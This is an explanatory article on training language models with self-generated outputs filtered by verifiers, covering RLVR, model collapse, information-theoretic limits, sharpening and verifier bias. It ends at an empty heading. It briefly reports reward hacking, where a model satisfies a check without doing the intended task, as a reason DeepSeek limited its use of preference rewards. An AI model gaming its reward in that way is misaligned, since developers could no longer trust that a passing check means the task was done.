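# External verifiers and model judgment as sources of improvement in AI models trained on synthetic data

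## How a model is trained on its own checked outputs

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make example texts more probable. At first, nearly all the examples were web pages, books and code written by people. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is produced by a model rather than collected from people or the world. Much of this data is checked before it is used. For example, when a model writes code, developers can test it and add the programs that pass to the training set. They leave out the programs that fail or count them against the model. Repeating this process creates a synthetic-data loop, in which a model generates outputs, something selects or scores them,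 and a developer trains a model on the result. When the model improves, it is far from obvious whether the improvement comes from the model or the check, because the model produces all the solutions but can't reliably distinguish the good ones from the bad.

Some proposals would forbid AI systems from improving AI systems, and training a model on its own checked outputs might or might not count. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), present their training on checked attempts as a path towards recursive self-improvement, which strictly means AI systems building better AI systems that then do the same, with little or no human work. Another engineer could describe the same run as a program practising against tests. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, credit this kind of training for the reasoning results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and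 the Qwen3 series. A ban would therefore either cover ordinary industrial practice or exempt a large part of how models now improve.

### One round, with ten attempts

In each round, the model makes several attempts at a task, which differ because it samples its outputs from a probability distribution. A checker, which is anything that scores or accepts a model's output, evaluates each attempt. The developer then updates the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model.

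Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or nothing if there is none. A programmer has written three tests: [3, 1, 2] must give 2, [5, 5, 4] must give 4, and [−1, −2, −3] must give −2. The model writes ten programs. Six of them sort the list and take the second-to-last item, so they return 5 for [5, 5, 4], where the largest number occurs twice. Two keep track of the largest and second-largest values but start both at zero, so they return 0 for the negative numbers. The last two remove duplicates before sorting and pass all three tests.

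The simplest thing to do with this result is to delete the eight failures and train on the two passing programs as though a person had written them. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning and describe the data that it yields with a short formula:

π_acc(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · a(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing program y for task x, and a is 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The checker only removes failing programs from the model's output, so the passing programs keep their relative proportions. If the model wrote one correct solution twice as often as another, that solution is still twice as common in the training data.

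The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a numerical reward and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. When an automatic check supplies the reward, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An older method took the reward from a second network that imitates human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a fixed function that gives a constant reward if the answer is verifiably right and none otherwise. As Li and colleagues point out, the rewarded attempts are synthetic data even when people supplied the questions and answers.

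A common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares each attempt with the others on the same task. The training weight of attempt i, its "advantage", is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards of the whole group. In the example two rewards are 1 and eight are 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each failing one gets −0.5. Training pushes the first two up and the other eight down, so the failures do some of the teaching, whereas plain filtering throws them away. Had all ten passed, or all ten failed, every reward would equal the mean and there would be nothing to push on. Xiaomi's team drop such groups from the batch.

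One of the two successful programs crashes on the list [7], for which it should return nothing. No test covers that case, so the faulty program gets the same +2 as the correct one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

Real training runs use the same process at a larger scale. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Xiaomi's 2026 run used about 25,000 attempts per step, averaging more than 100,000 tokens each.

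Without the checking step, models tend to get worse over successive rounds of training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process without filtering. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. This loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on unfiltered model output is called model collapse. Mixing a random tenth of the original data into each round kept the degradation small.

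Researchers have since used the term "model collapse" in different ways. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of them conflicting. He et al. use it in another way, for the breakdown of models that train on rewards they generate themselves, where the model acts as its own filter. A finding about unfiltered text, on its own, is weak evidence about a training loop with a working checker.

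### From proof checkers to confidence

In the example, the three tests alone determined how the answers were sorted. Other training loops use different checks, which vary in who set the standard for a good answer and in what the verdict on a particular answer depends on.

| Checker | Who fixed the standard | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The designers of the logic, and whoever stated the theorem | Whether each step follows by the rules |
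| Unit tests | Whoever chose the inputs and the expected results | What the program does on those inputs |
| Answer key | Whoever solved the problem beforehand | Whether the final answer matches, whatever the reasoning |
| Simulator | The engineers who built it and defined success in it | How the simulated world responds |
| Learned reward model | The raters whose comparisons trained it | A network's extrapolation from those comparisons |
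| Model grader | Whoever wrote the grading instructions | Another model's reading of the answer |
| Majority vote | Nobody outside the model | Which answer the model gives most often |
| Confidence | Nobody outside the model | The probabilities that the model gives its own words |

The first four are external verifiers, checkers whose verdict does not depend on the trained model's opinion. The last four are forms of model judgment, in which a model produces the verdict. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks checkers in much the same order and reports that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked checkers. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. That caution is right because tasks that allow a proof checker differ from tasks that need a grader, so comparing results across papers cannot show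 whether stronger improvement comes from a better checker or an easier subject.

An external verifier can be wrong. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. Tests miss faults, as in [7], and can also reject correct programs for lacking details that the task never mentioned. An external verifier does, however, give consistent verdicts. Xiaomi's team ruled out model graders for its computer-security tasks, which ask for an input that triggers a particular bug, because the same input got different verdicts on different runs. Instead, the team compares the type and location of the crash with a recorded report.

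A learned reward model is harder to classify as either an external verifier or model judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function r so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only differences between scores have meaning. After the fitting, the network scores new answers by extrapolating from these comparisons, and no rater looks at the new answers. The raters can also be models. For R1's helpfulness score, DeepSeek took the comparisons from its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times, and kept 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage,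 because it had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure.

Many working systems combine external verifiers with model judgment. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), some questions have a free-form reference answer, which is an external standard, and a model judges whether an attempt matches it. Xiaomi's run uses unit tests for code, automatic checks on databases and file formats, and rubric items that an earlier version of the same model grades. Agents, meaning models that act through software tools, wrote some of the tests. A grader that isn't retrained during the run is also a borderline case. Li and colleagues count it as an external signal because its standard doesn't change along with the model in training.

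In the methods at the bottom of the table, the model supplies both the answer and the standard for judging it. A majority-vote reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often. One version of a confidence reward that He and colleagues list is the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. On the input [5, 5, 4], six of the ten programs return 5 and four return 4, so 5 wins the vote. The six faulty programs get an advantage of about +0.8, and the two that pass the tests get about −1.2. If the model had been right more often than wrong, the same vote would have favoured correct programs without human labour, which is why researchers take the method seriously.

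### Cause, information and responsibility

People who disagree about whether such a model "improved itself" are often answering different questions. One question is what caused the gain. Without the tests, the model would be trained on all ten of its programs and would learn to write what it already writes, with about two in ten passing. The tests were therefore necessary, but so was the model's ability to write some passing programs, since otherwise the tests would reject everything and the model would gain nothing. Because both were necessary, no fixed percentage of the gain belongs to either one. An experiment can measure how much of the gain is lost when researchers replace the tests with a vote, for example, or one model with another.

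The information behind an improvement can come from the model or from the checker. The tests held only three inputs and three expected results; the model already had the idea of removing duplicates, most likely from code that people wrote. But a checker can also add knowledge of its own. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies linear regression, a simple statistical model, and finds that repeated filtering draws the result towards the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier steers it away from the truth. A majority vote adds no outside information, but it may still improve the model by making it settle on an answer it already tended to give. The generation-verification gap, which is how much selection by a given checker can add, varies with the model and the task.

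People and institutions, not the compiler, are responsible for choosing the tasks, judging three tests to be enough, paying for the run and releasing the model. Suppose the trained model habitually writes programs that crash on the input [7]. The habit came from the model, and the missing test let training reinforce it, but neither fact determines whether the programmer who stopped at three tests or the company that relied on them is responsible for the crash.

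### Three meanings of "closed loop"

Much of the literature calls these loops "closed", in at least three senses. In the first, the loop takes in nothing from outside. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses the term for training on samples that the loop itself produces, and proposes turning to an external pool of samples once this training stops helping. Li and colleagues use a more exact term, "information-closed loop", for a loop that receives no signal from outside the model after it starts.

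Chen and colleagues, in their classification of the field, call a loop closed when the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as a "closed-loop lifecycle", mostly meaning that the results of one stage feed the next. It expressly allows external verifiers and teacher models.

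If the ten-attempt loop runs overnight with nobody watching, it is closed in the second and third senses but open in the first, because the programmer's tests still supply a signal that the model did not make. The senses are easy to confuse, even within one work. Later in their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that "pure closed loops degrade", meaning loops without outside grounding. A reader who applied the earlier definition would wrongly take this as evidence that training without human review must degrade. An information-closed loop also stays closed if a person watches every round but changes nothing.

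## Whether a checker adds information: the theoretical arguments

Information theory gives an exact sense in which an information-closed loop cannot learn about the world. The argument uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is a truthful report of it, I(X; Y) is 1 bit. Suppose someone who never saw the coin writes a note Z from the report alone. The note can repeat the report or garble it, but it can't contain more about the coin than the report did. The data-processing inequality states this in general: whenever X affects Z only through Y, a chain written X → Y → Z,

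I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Li and colleagues apply the inequality to training. Let X be whatever determines which answers are right, Z_t the model's parameters after round t, and D_t the synthetic data of that round. In an information-closed loop, the model produces D_t from Z_t and some random numbers, and training produces Z_{t+1} from D_t and more random numbers. The chain is therefore X → Z_t → D_t → Z_{t+1}. The data can't contain more about X than the model that wrote them, so I(X; D_t) ≤ I(X; Z_t). The next model can't contain more than its data, so I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; D_t). Together these give, for every round,

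I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

The proof assumes that nothing depending on X enters the loop after it starts, and that the random numbers are independent of X. Li and colleagues also treat the new model as a function of the data alone, but developers usually continue training from the old parameters. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* lets the new model depend on both the data and the old parameters, and reaches the same limit, because the data add nothing about X that the old parameters lacked. The first assumption is easy to break by accident. For example, a developer who runs a closed loop eight times and keeps the run with the best test score lets in up to log2(8) = 3 bits about the right answers.

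### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality only sets a ceiling, which a loop that loses nothing also satisfies, so it doesn't by itself predict collapse, which Li and colleagues call the predicted outcome of a closed loop. The losses come from finite samples and imperfect training. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that perfect training on unlimited samples from a model would copy the model. They work out a simple case with N samples per round, in which each new model copies the frequencies in its sample. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each round. With 100 samples per round, a little over a third of it is left on average after 100 rounds. Neural networks do more than copy frequencies, so this case explains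 one cause of collapse but doesn't predict how fast it happens in a language model.

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) adds a remedy to a similar account of collapse. In each round, the developer mixes the model's samples with a share λ of an "entropy reservoir", which is any source of sufficiently varied data. Without a reservoir, the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, falls towards a limit of log m for m samples. With one, it stays above λ times the reservoir's own minimum entropy, less an allowance for training error. Chen's rate for the fall in entropy is doubtful, because the proof assumes that the slope of the entropy function changes at a bounded speed. That assumption fails for Shannon entropy as probabilities approach zero, as they do in collapse. More usefully, the paper counts both real text and a uniform distribution, which is pure noise, as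 reservoirs. A developer can therefore keep a model's outputs varied without giving it any facts.

The inequality doesn't limit accuracy either, which is why a majority vote can help a model without any outside information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about correctness. In 16 such runs on an intermediate version of the open model OLMo-2, accuracy on synthetic arithmetic started at 13.5%, rose by 4.5 points on average and reached 80.0% in the best run. The average is the fairer figure, since choosing the best of 16 runs by test score adds up to 4 bits of information. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the model already had but did not fully use.

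### Three bits from a perfect checker

An external checker opens the loop. If S stands for its verdicts, the new model depends on both Z_t and S, and the ceiling that Li and colleagues derive becomes

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is the information about X that the verdicts contain and the model's parameters don't. It is zero if the parameters already determine every verdict, or if the checker merely follows the model, as when Li and colleagues retrained a judge on its own verdicts until it rejected nearly everything.

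Suppose that a perfect checker accepts all correct solutions and only those, and that one attempt in eight passes. Filtering then makes each correct solution eight times as probable. The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Every accepted solution has the same ratio, so the divergence is log2(8) = 3 bits. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the general rule that the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the pass rate. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that training on the accepted solutions moves the model towards this filtered distribution.

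| Attempts that pass | Shift per accepted solution | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 8 | 3 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 bits | about 0.01 bits |
| None | undefined | 0 bits |

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit on average, and much less when the result is easy to guess. At a pass rate of one in eight, a pass carries 3 bits and a failure about 0.19, so eight attempts yield about 4.35 bits on average. When no attempt passes, the model learns nothing from even a very good checker. In later rounds, once the model has learned to pass every time, the same checker adds no more information on the same tasks.

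Three bits is very little information compared with a solution of several hundred words. If the model's choices averaged half a bit per token, specifying a 400-token solution would take 200 bits, and knowing that it passed would reduce this to 197. Many of those 197 bits record arbitrary choices, such as variable names, so they shouldn't all be credited to the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues make a related point about reference solutions. If 1,024 programs are equally acceptable, specifying one of them takes 10 bits that have no bearing on correctness. A model that learns to copy a reference solution has to learn those 10 bits too, whereas a checker accepts any of the programs. Three bits about correctness can therefore be more useful than a longer message. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative, and it doesn't predict how many samples a given loop needs.

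### Facts and computation

The main objection to this account is that the checkers that work best may add no information. A proof checker's verdict follows from the proof, the theorem and the rules of the logic, and a model trained on textbooks may already contain those rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could then work out every verdict from the model's parameters and the proof. On that reading, I(X; S | Z_t) is zero, and training against a proof checker counts as information-closed. Mao and colleagues make the same point about any mathematical problem with a single right answer. The question already determines the answer, so H(answer | question) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty. If a proof checker improves such a model, it must do so by supplying reliable computation rather than new facts.

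A physical measurement supplies facts that reasoning from axioms cannot, such as the weight of a particular stone. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) expresses the gain from an observation o as I(Y; o | s), where Y is the answer and s is the model's reasoning so far. This gain can be positive even when further reasoning would add nothing.

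A unit test can save the model some reasoning or give it new information. In the earlier example, the test that [5, 5, 4] must give 4 follows from the word "distinct" in the task, so it only saves the model from having to apply the definition correctly. If the programmer had asked for the "second-largest value" without saying how to treat ties, the same test would have supplied a fact about what the programmer wanted. A test that times a program on a particular chip supplies a fact about the chip.

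Zenil and colleagues describe this difference by separating the total information in a body of evidence from the part that a learner with limited resources can access. Their example amounts to hiding a ball in one of n boxes. With eight boxes, the contents determine the ball's position, which is 3 bits of information. A learner who opens no boxes gets 0 bits, one who opens four gets 2 on average, and one who opens seven gets all 3. In general, the accessible information is the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract. It grows with the budget but never exceeds the total. More computation therefore improves access to what the evidence already implies, while a new observation raises the total. Zenil and colleagues list independent verification beside observation as a possible source of new input. Under their own definitions, however, a proof checker whose rules the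 model already has improves access rather than raising the total.

Their classification of training loops includes the "closed distributional loop", in which each model learns mainly to match its predecessor's output. In an "externally evaluated loop", the model still produces most of the data, but rules, a test or a measurement selects among its outputs. In a "mechanism-seeking loop", the system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as a program or a causal model, derives consequences that were not in its training data and tests them. A proof checker and a thermometer both make a loop externally evaluated, so the classification doesn't separate checkers that bring in facts, like the thermometer, from those that don't.

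Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what computation can add. They start from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules and games against itself. The rules make a short program, yet the trained network holds megabytes of strategy. By Shannon's measure this is puzzling, because deterministic processing can't increase information. Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They consider every program P that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

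|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing power can learn. For that program, the second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

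To test the idea, they trained language models to predict a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a fixed updating rule. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as computing power grew, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create learnable structure but doesn't always do so. The experiment had no checker. Epiplexity also measures how much a model can learn from data, whether or not what it learns is useful for a particular task.

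The value of a checker therefore depends on the model that learns from it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulators, arguing that a deterministic simulator can teach a learner that lacks its source code, but that the learnable information can collapse once the learner has the code. It need not collapse, since AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start and still had to learn nearly everything about playing well.

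### How the gain shrinks over rounds

A loop can also run out of new material. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* tracks this by fitting a small language model to each round's questions and answers and using it to predict the next round's. The "learnable information gain" C_t is the amount by which its predictions are worse for round t than for round t−1. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly,

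C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

where p_t is the distribution of round t's data. The first term measures how far the data have moved, and the other two give the change in their variety. Suppose the loop contracts, meaning that the data move no further in each round than in the last and the change in variety doesn't grow. Then C_t can't rise, and it falls to zero if both changes die away. Data from outside break the condition by moving the distribution again, so the gain can recover.

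In a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics problems, the gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped the loop when the gain ran out and continued with external questions. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.55 to 55.67.

These results fit the theorem, but they are weaker evidence about information from the world than the name "information gain" suggests. C_t measures novelty relative to the previous round, so a batch of nonsense would also score highly. The run that declined accepted only answers that matched the true ones, so it had an external verifier throughout, and the data-processing inequality can't explain its decline. A better explanation is that the model's output narrowed, since the chance that at least one of eight attempts was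 correct fell from 75.4% to 55.6% after the peak. In the second experiment, the outside pool contributed only questions. The model wrote the solutions and checked them by majority vote, so the improvement came from new problems rather than new answers.

Zenil and colleagues show that outside data can keep a training loop from drifting even as their share of the training data shrinks. In their simplest case, each round mixes true data with the model's own output. If the share of true data in round t is 1/(t+2), the initial error eventually disappears, but if the share is 1/(t+2)², half of the error remains permanently.

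### What "the gain comes from the environment" can mean

The claim that a gain "comes from the environment" is literally true when the check depends on something the model could not have derived. If a test times programs on a new chip, everything the model newly learns about that chip's speed comes from the measurements. Similarly, if a test reveals what a programmer wanted, the model learns this from the test, along with any mistakes the test contains.

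A proof checker can add information only in the sense that it does work the model would do unreliably, and its verdicts are used to direct the training. A model could in principle apply the same rules line by line. If it made no errors, its verdicts and the resulting training would be the same, although the checking would now be model judgment. The reliability of the checking matters here, and a separate program is currently a convenient way to achieve it.

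In both cases, the environment contributed only a few bits of information about each solution and didn't contain the solutions themselves. A simple environment can still lead to a large gain, as the short rules of chess show, so we can't infer a limit on a loop's results from the size of its checker. Models can also improve when the rewards come from a majority vote or are even random, so improvement in a loop with an external verifier isn't enough to show that the verifier caused it.

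## What statistical models predict about repeated training on filtered data

Counting bits doesn't show how much more accurate a model will become, or for how many rounds the gains will last. For a single round, the usual measure is the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues defined in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Let f be the model that generates answers and g the checker. Each answer y to a task x has a true quality u(x, y), say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average quality J(f) is the model's accuracy. The checker's score gives each answer a weight w(x, y), for example 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it. Let f_w be the model's distribution after selection, given by the earlier formula for rejection sampling with w in place of a. The gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

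gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In the earlier example, only one of the ten programs was right on every input, including [7]. The three tests kept that program and one faulty one, raising accuracy from 10% to 50%, a gap of 40 points. A majority vote on [5, 5, 4] would have kept only six programs, all faulty, lowering accuracy from 10% to 0%, a gap of −10 points.

Song and colleagues mainly study gap(f, f), where a model grades its own answers. The answer key plays no part in the selection, and the researchers use it only afterwards to measure u. For a single task, the gap works out as

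Cov(w, u) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average run over the model's own answers. Self-grading therefore helps whenever better answers tend to get higher weights, even if the grades contain many mistakes.

Training must then reproduce the selected distribution, and it can also change the model in other ways. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions rose in the first round by more than the gap. The extra gain came from learning to write answers in the required format, so comparing accuracy only before and after training would have overstated the benefit of the model's self-checking.

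Their measurements, which used 128 answers per question, also show that the gap depends on both the generator and the verifier. The smallest models had gaps of zero or less under nearly every grading method, although they solved some of the problems. A stronger verifier gave a larger gap for the same generator, but a stronger generator gave a smaller gap for the same verifier because its mistakes were harder to spot. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points from checking its own answers. The smaller versions gained almost nothing because they couldn't carry out the check.

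### Sharpening: concentrating on answers the model already favours

The data-processing inequality rules out new information in a loop with no outside help, so any gain must come from better use of what the model already holds. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe one way this could work, which they call sharpening. In the simplest version, the model's reward for an answer is the log-probability that the original model gives it:

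r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

A perfectly sharpened model would always return the answer with the highest reward. When the reward is the answer's probability under the model, greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss that answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an answer of probability 6%, while the most probable complete answer starts with B and has probability 40%. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

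A developer can sharpen a model by sampling many answers, keeping the most probable and training on it. This works only if the sample includes the model's most probable answer, y*. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is by the average of 1/π_base(y* | x), which they call the "coverage coefficient". If y* has a probability of one in a thousand on every task, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to it. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement, but the proof needs extra assumptions about the model's structure.

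With ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward, the ideal result is

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, β = 1 squares them and gives 69% and 31%. With β = 1/4 the split becomes 88% to 12%. If the first answer is right, accuracy rises from 60% to 88%. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 40% to 12%, and nothing inside the procedure distinguishes the two cases.

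In experiments by Huang and colleagues, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to be useful, and sometimes the method selected short answers that left out the reasoning. The researchers then trained on the selected answers in four promising cases. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy ended 19% above the original model's greedy accuracy on competition mathematics and about 2% above it on school mathematics. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run. They also found that 50 attempts nearly always included a correct one, so a perfect external checker could have found correct answers to far more questions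 than the models' own probabilities did. On true-or-false questions, however, 50 attempts will include the right answer largely by chance.

### Why repeated filtering ends at the verifier's estimate

An external verifier changes where the loop ends up. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* works this out for data that follow a linear formula, y = xᵀθ* + noise, where θ* stands for the true coefficients. A developer fits a first estimate to a small set of real data, generates artificial data points from it, refits on the points that a verifier accepts, and repeats. The verifier has coefficients of its own, θ_c, called its "knowledge center", and accepts a point if

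|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets how strict the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The developer sees only a yes or no for each point, not θ_c itself.

The first round helps by reducing variance. The initial estimate depends on which real data the developer happened to collect. If it is too high, the verifier rejects more of the high points and the refitted estimate comes down; the opposite happens if it is too low. Estimates that started from different samples therefore end up closer together. If the filter shrinks these chance deviations by 30%, their variance falls by about half, since 0.7² = 0.49. A biased verifier also pulls every estimate in the same wrong direction, so the round reduces overall error only if the added squared bias is smaller than the variance removed. Generating the synthetic points adds some variance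 too, but this becomes negligible when enough points pass the filter.

Over many rounds the pull towards θ_c accumulates. If θ_k is the estimate after k rounds, p the number of coefficients, σ² the noise variance and n_j the number of accepted points per coefficient in round j, then for some ρ between 0 and 1,

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ_j ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

The first term shrinks geometrically. The second also goes to zero if the number of accepted points keeps growing, so the estimate converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

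A one-dimensional example shows why early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 10.2, the first estimate is 9, and each round halves the distance to the centre. The next estimates are 9.6, 9.9, 10.05 and 10.125, and later ones approach 10.2. The error falls from 1 to 0.05 in three rounds, then rises towards 0.2. With the same model and verifier, a developer could therefore report a large improvement after round three or a decline after later rounds.

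In this setting, the verifier alone determines the final accuracy. The real data set only the starting point, and their influence fades with each round. Without a verifier, retraining doesn't move the estimate in any consistent direction. In that case, more samples can limit the build-up of random error, but they can't improve on the first estimate.

Three experiments agree with the theory. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate settled at the verifier's centre instead of the truth. The second experiment trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a separate network, the verifier, judged most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had been trained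 on all 60,000, so much of the generator's improvement came from information about real images that reached it through the verifier. When the verifier had seen fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

The third experiment used a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, to summarise news articles. In each round, the verifier kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The test score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training barely changed it. This verifier also relied on human work, since it needed a human-written summary of every article.

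### How strict the filter should be, and how noisy the generator

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that even a perfect verifier doesn't always work best at its strictest setting. The verifier in the paper compares each generated value with the exact right answer and accepts errors of up to δ. The generator adds random noise of size s to its predictions, much as a language model can sample more or less randomly.

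Some noise is essential. Suppose the right answer is 10, the model predicts 12 and the verifier accepts anything from 9.5 to 10.5. With almost no noise, every attempt lands near 12 and is rejected. The only accepted data then come from questions that the model already answers well, so retraining corrects very little. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, about 12% of attempts are accepted, and training on them moves the prediction towards 10. With a standard deviation of 20, only about 2% are accepted, which leaves little data for training.

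For a model with d coefficients, n real data points and m generated ones, the remaining error has two main parts, up to constant factors:

(d/n) · (δ/s)⁴ + d · δ · s / m

This form holds when the tolerance is smaller than the noise and the noise is at least as large as the model's typical initial error. The first part is error inherited from the original model, and the second is error from the randomness of the generated data. Halving δ divides the first part by 16 and the second by 2. More noise reduces the first part and increases the second, so an intermediate noise level is best.

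When the developer updates only some of the coefficients, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, tightening the filter can first reduce the total error and then increase it. Errors in the frozen coefficients act as additional noise in the accepted data, and a stricter filter leaves less data to average out that noise.

If the developer updates everything and the filter is tight enough relative to the noise, each round multiplies what is left of the initial squared error by at most (2/9)(δ/s)⁴, down to a floor set by the number of generated samples. Because this verifier is unbiased, the model approaches the truth. In a test on real data, Sheen and Zhou trained a linear model to predict how similar people would judge two sentences to be, and accepted generated scores that were close to the human ones. Intermediate strictness worked best even when they updated every coefficient. Disagreement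 among the human raters may explain this, because a very strict filter also preserves the raters' errors.

### When the checker accepts some wrong answers

Most real checkers accept some wrong answers, and how much this matters depends on the model. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and it checks 1,000 attempts.

| Correct attempts | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Share of accepted that is right |
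|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 50 | about 48 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

The checker is the same in every row. When 20% of the model's answers are correct, 200 of the 240 accepted answers are right. When only 1% are correct, about 10 of the 60 accepted answers are right, so a developer who moves to harder problems with the same checker ends up training mostly on errors. Filtering still improves the data considerably, raising the share of correct answers from 1% to about 17%.

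Accuracy in later rounds depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random or systematic. If each wrong answer has a fresh 5% chance of passing, every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20. A model that reproduces the accepted answers exactly would go from 1% correct to 17%, then to 80%, then to 99%. If the checker instead always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, as the three tests always accept a program that crashes on [7], then after one round the model produces only answers that pass, some of them wrong. The checker accepts all of these, so accuracy stays at 17% in every later round. Repetition therefore removes random checking errors but makes systematic ones permanent, as it did with the biased centre in the linear model.

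### Checking facts

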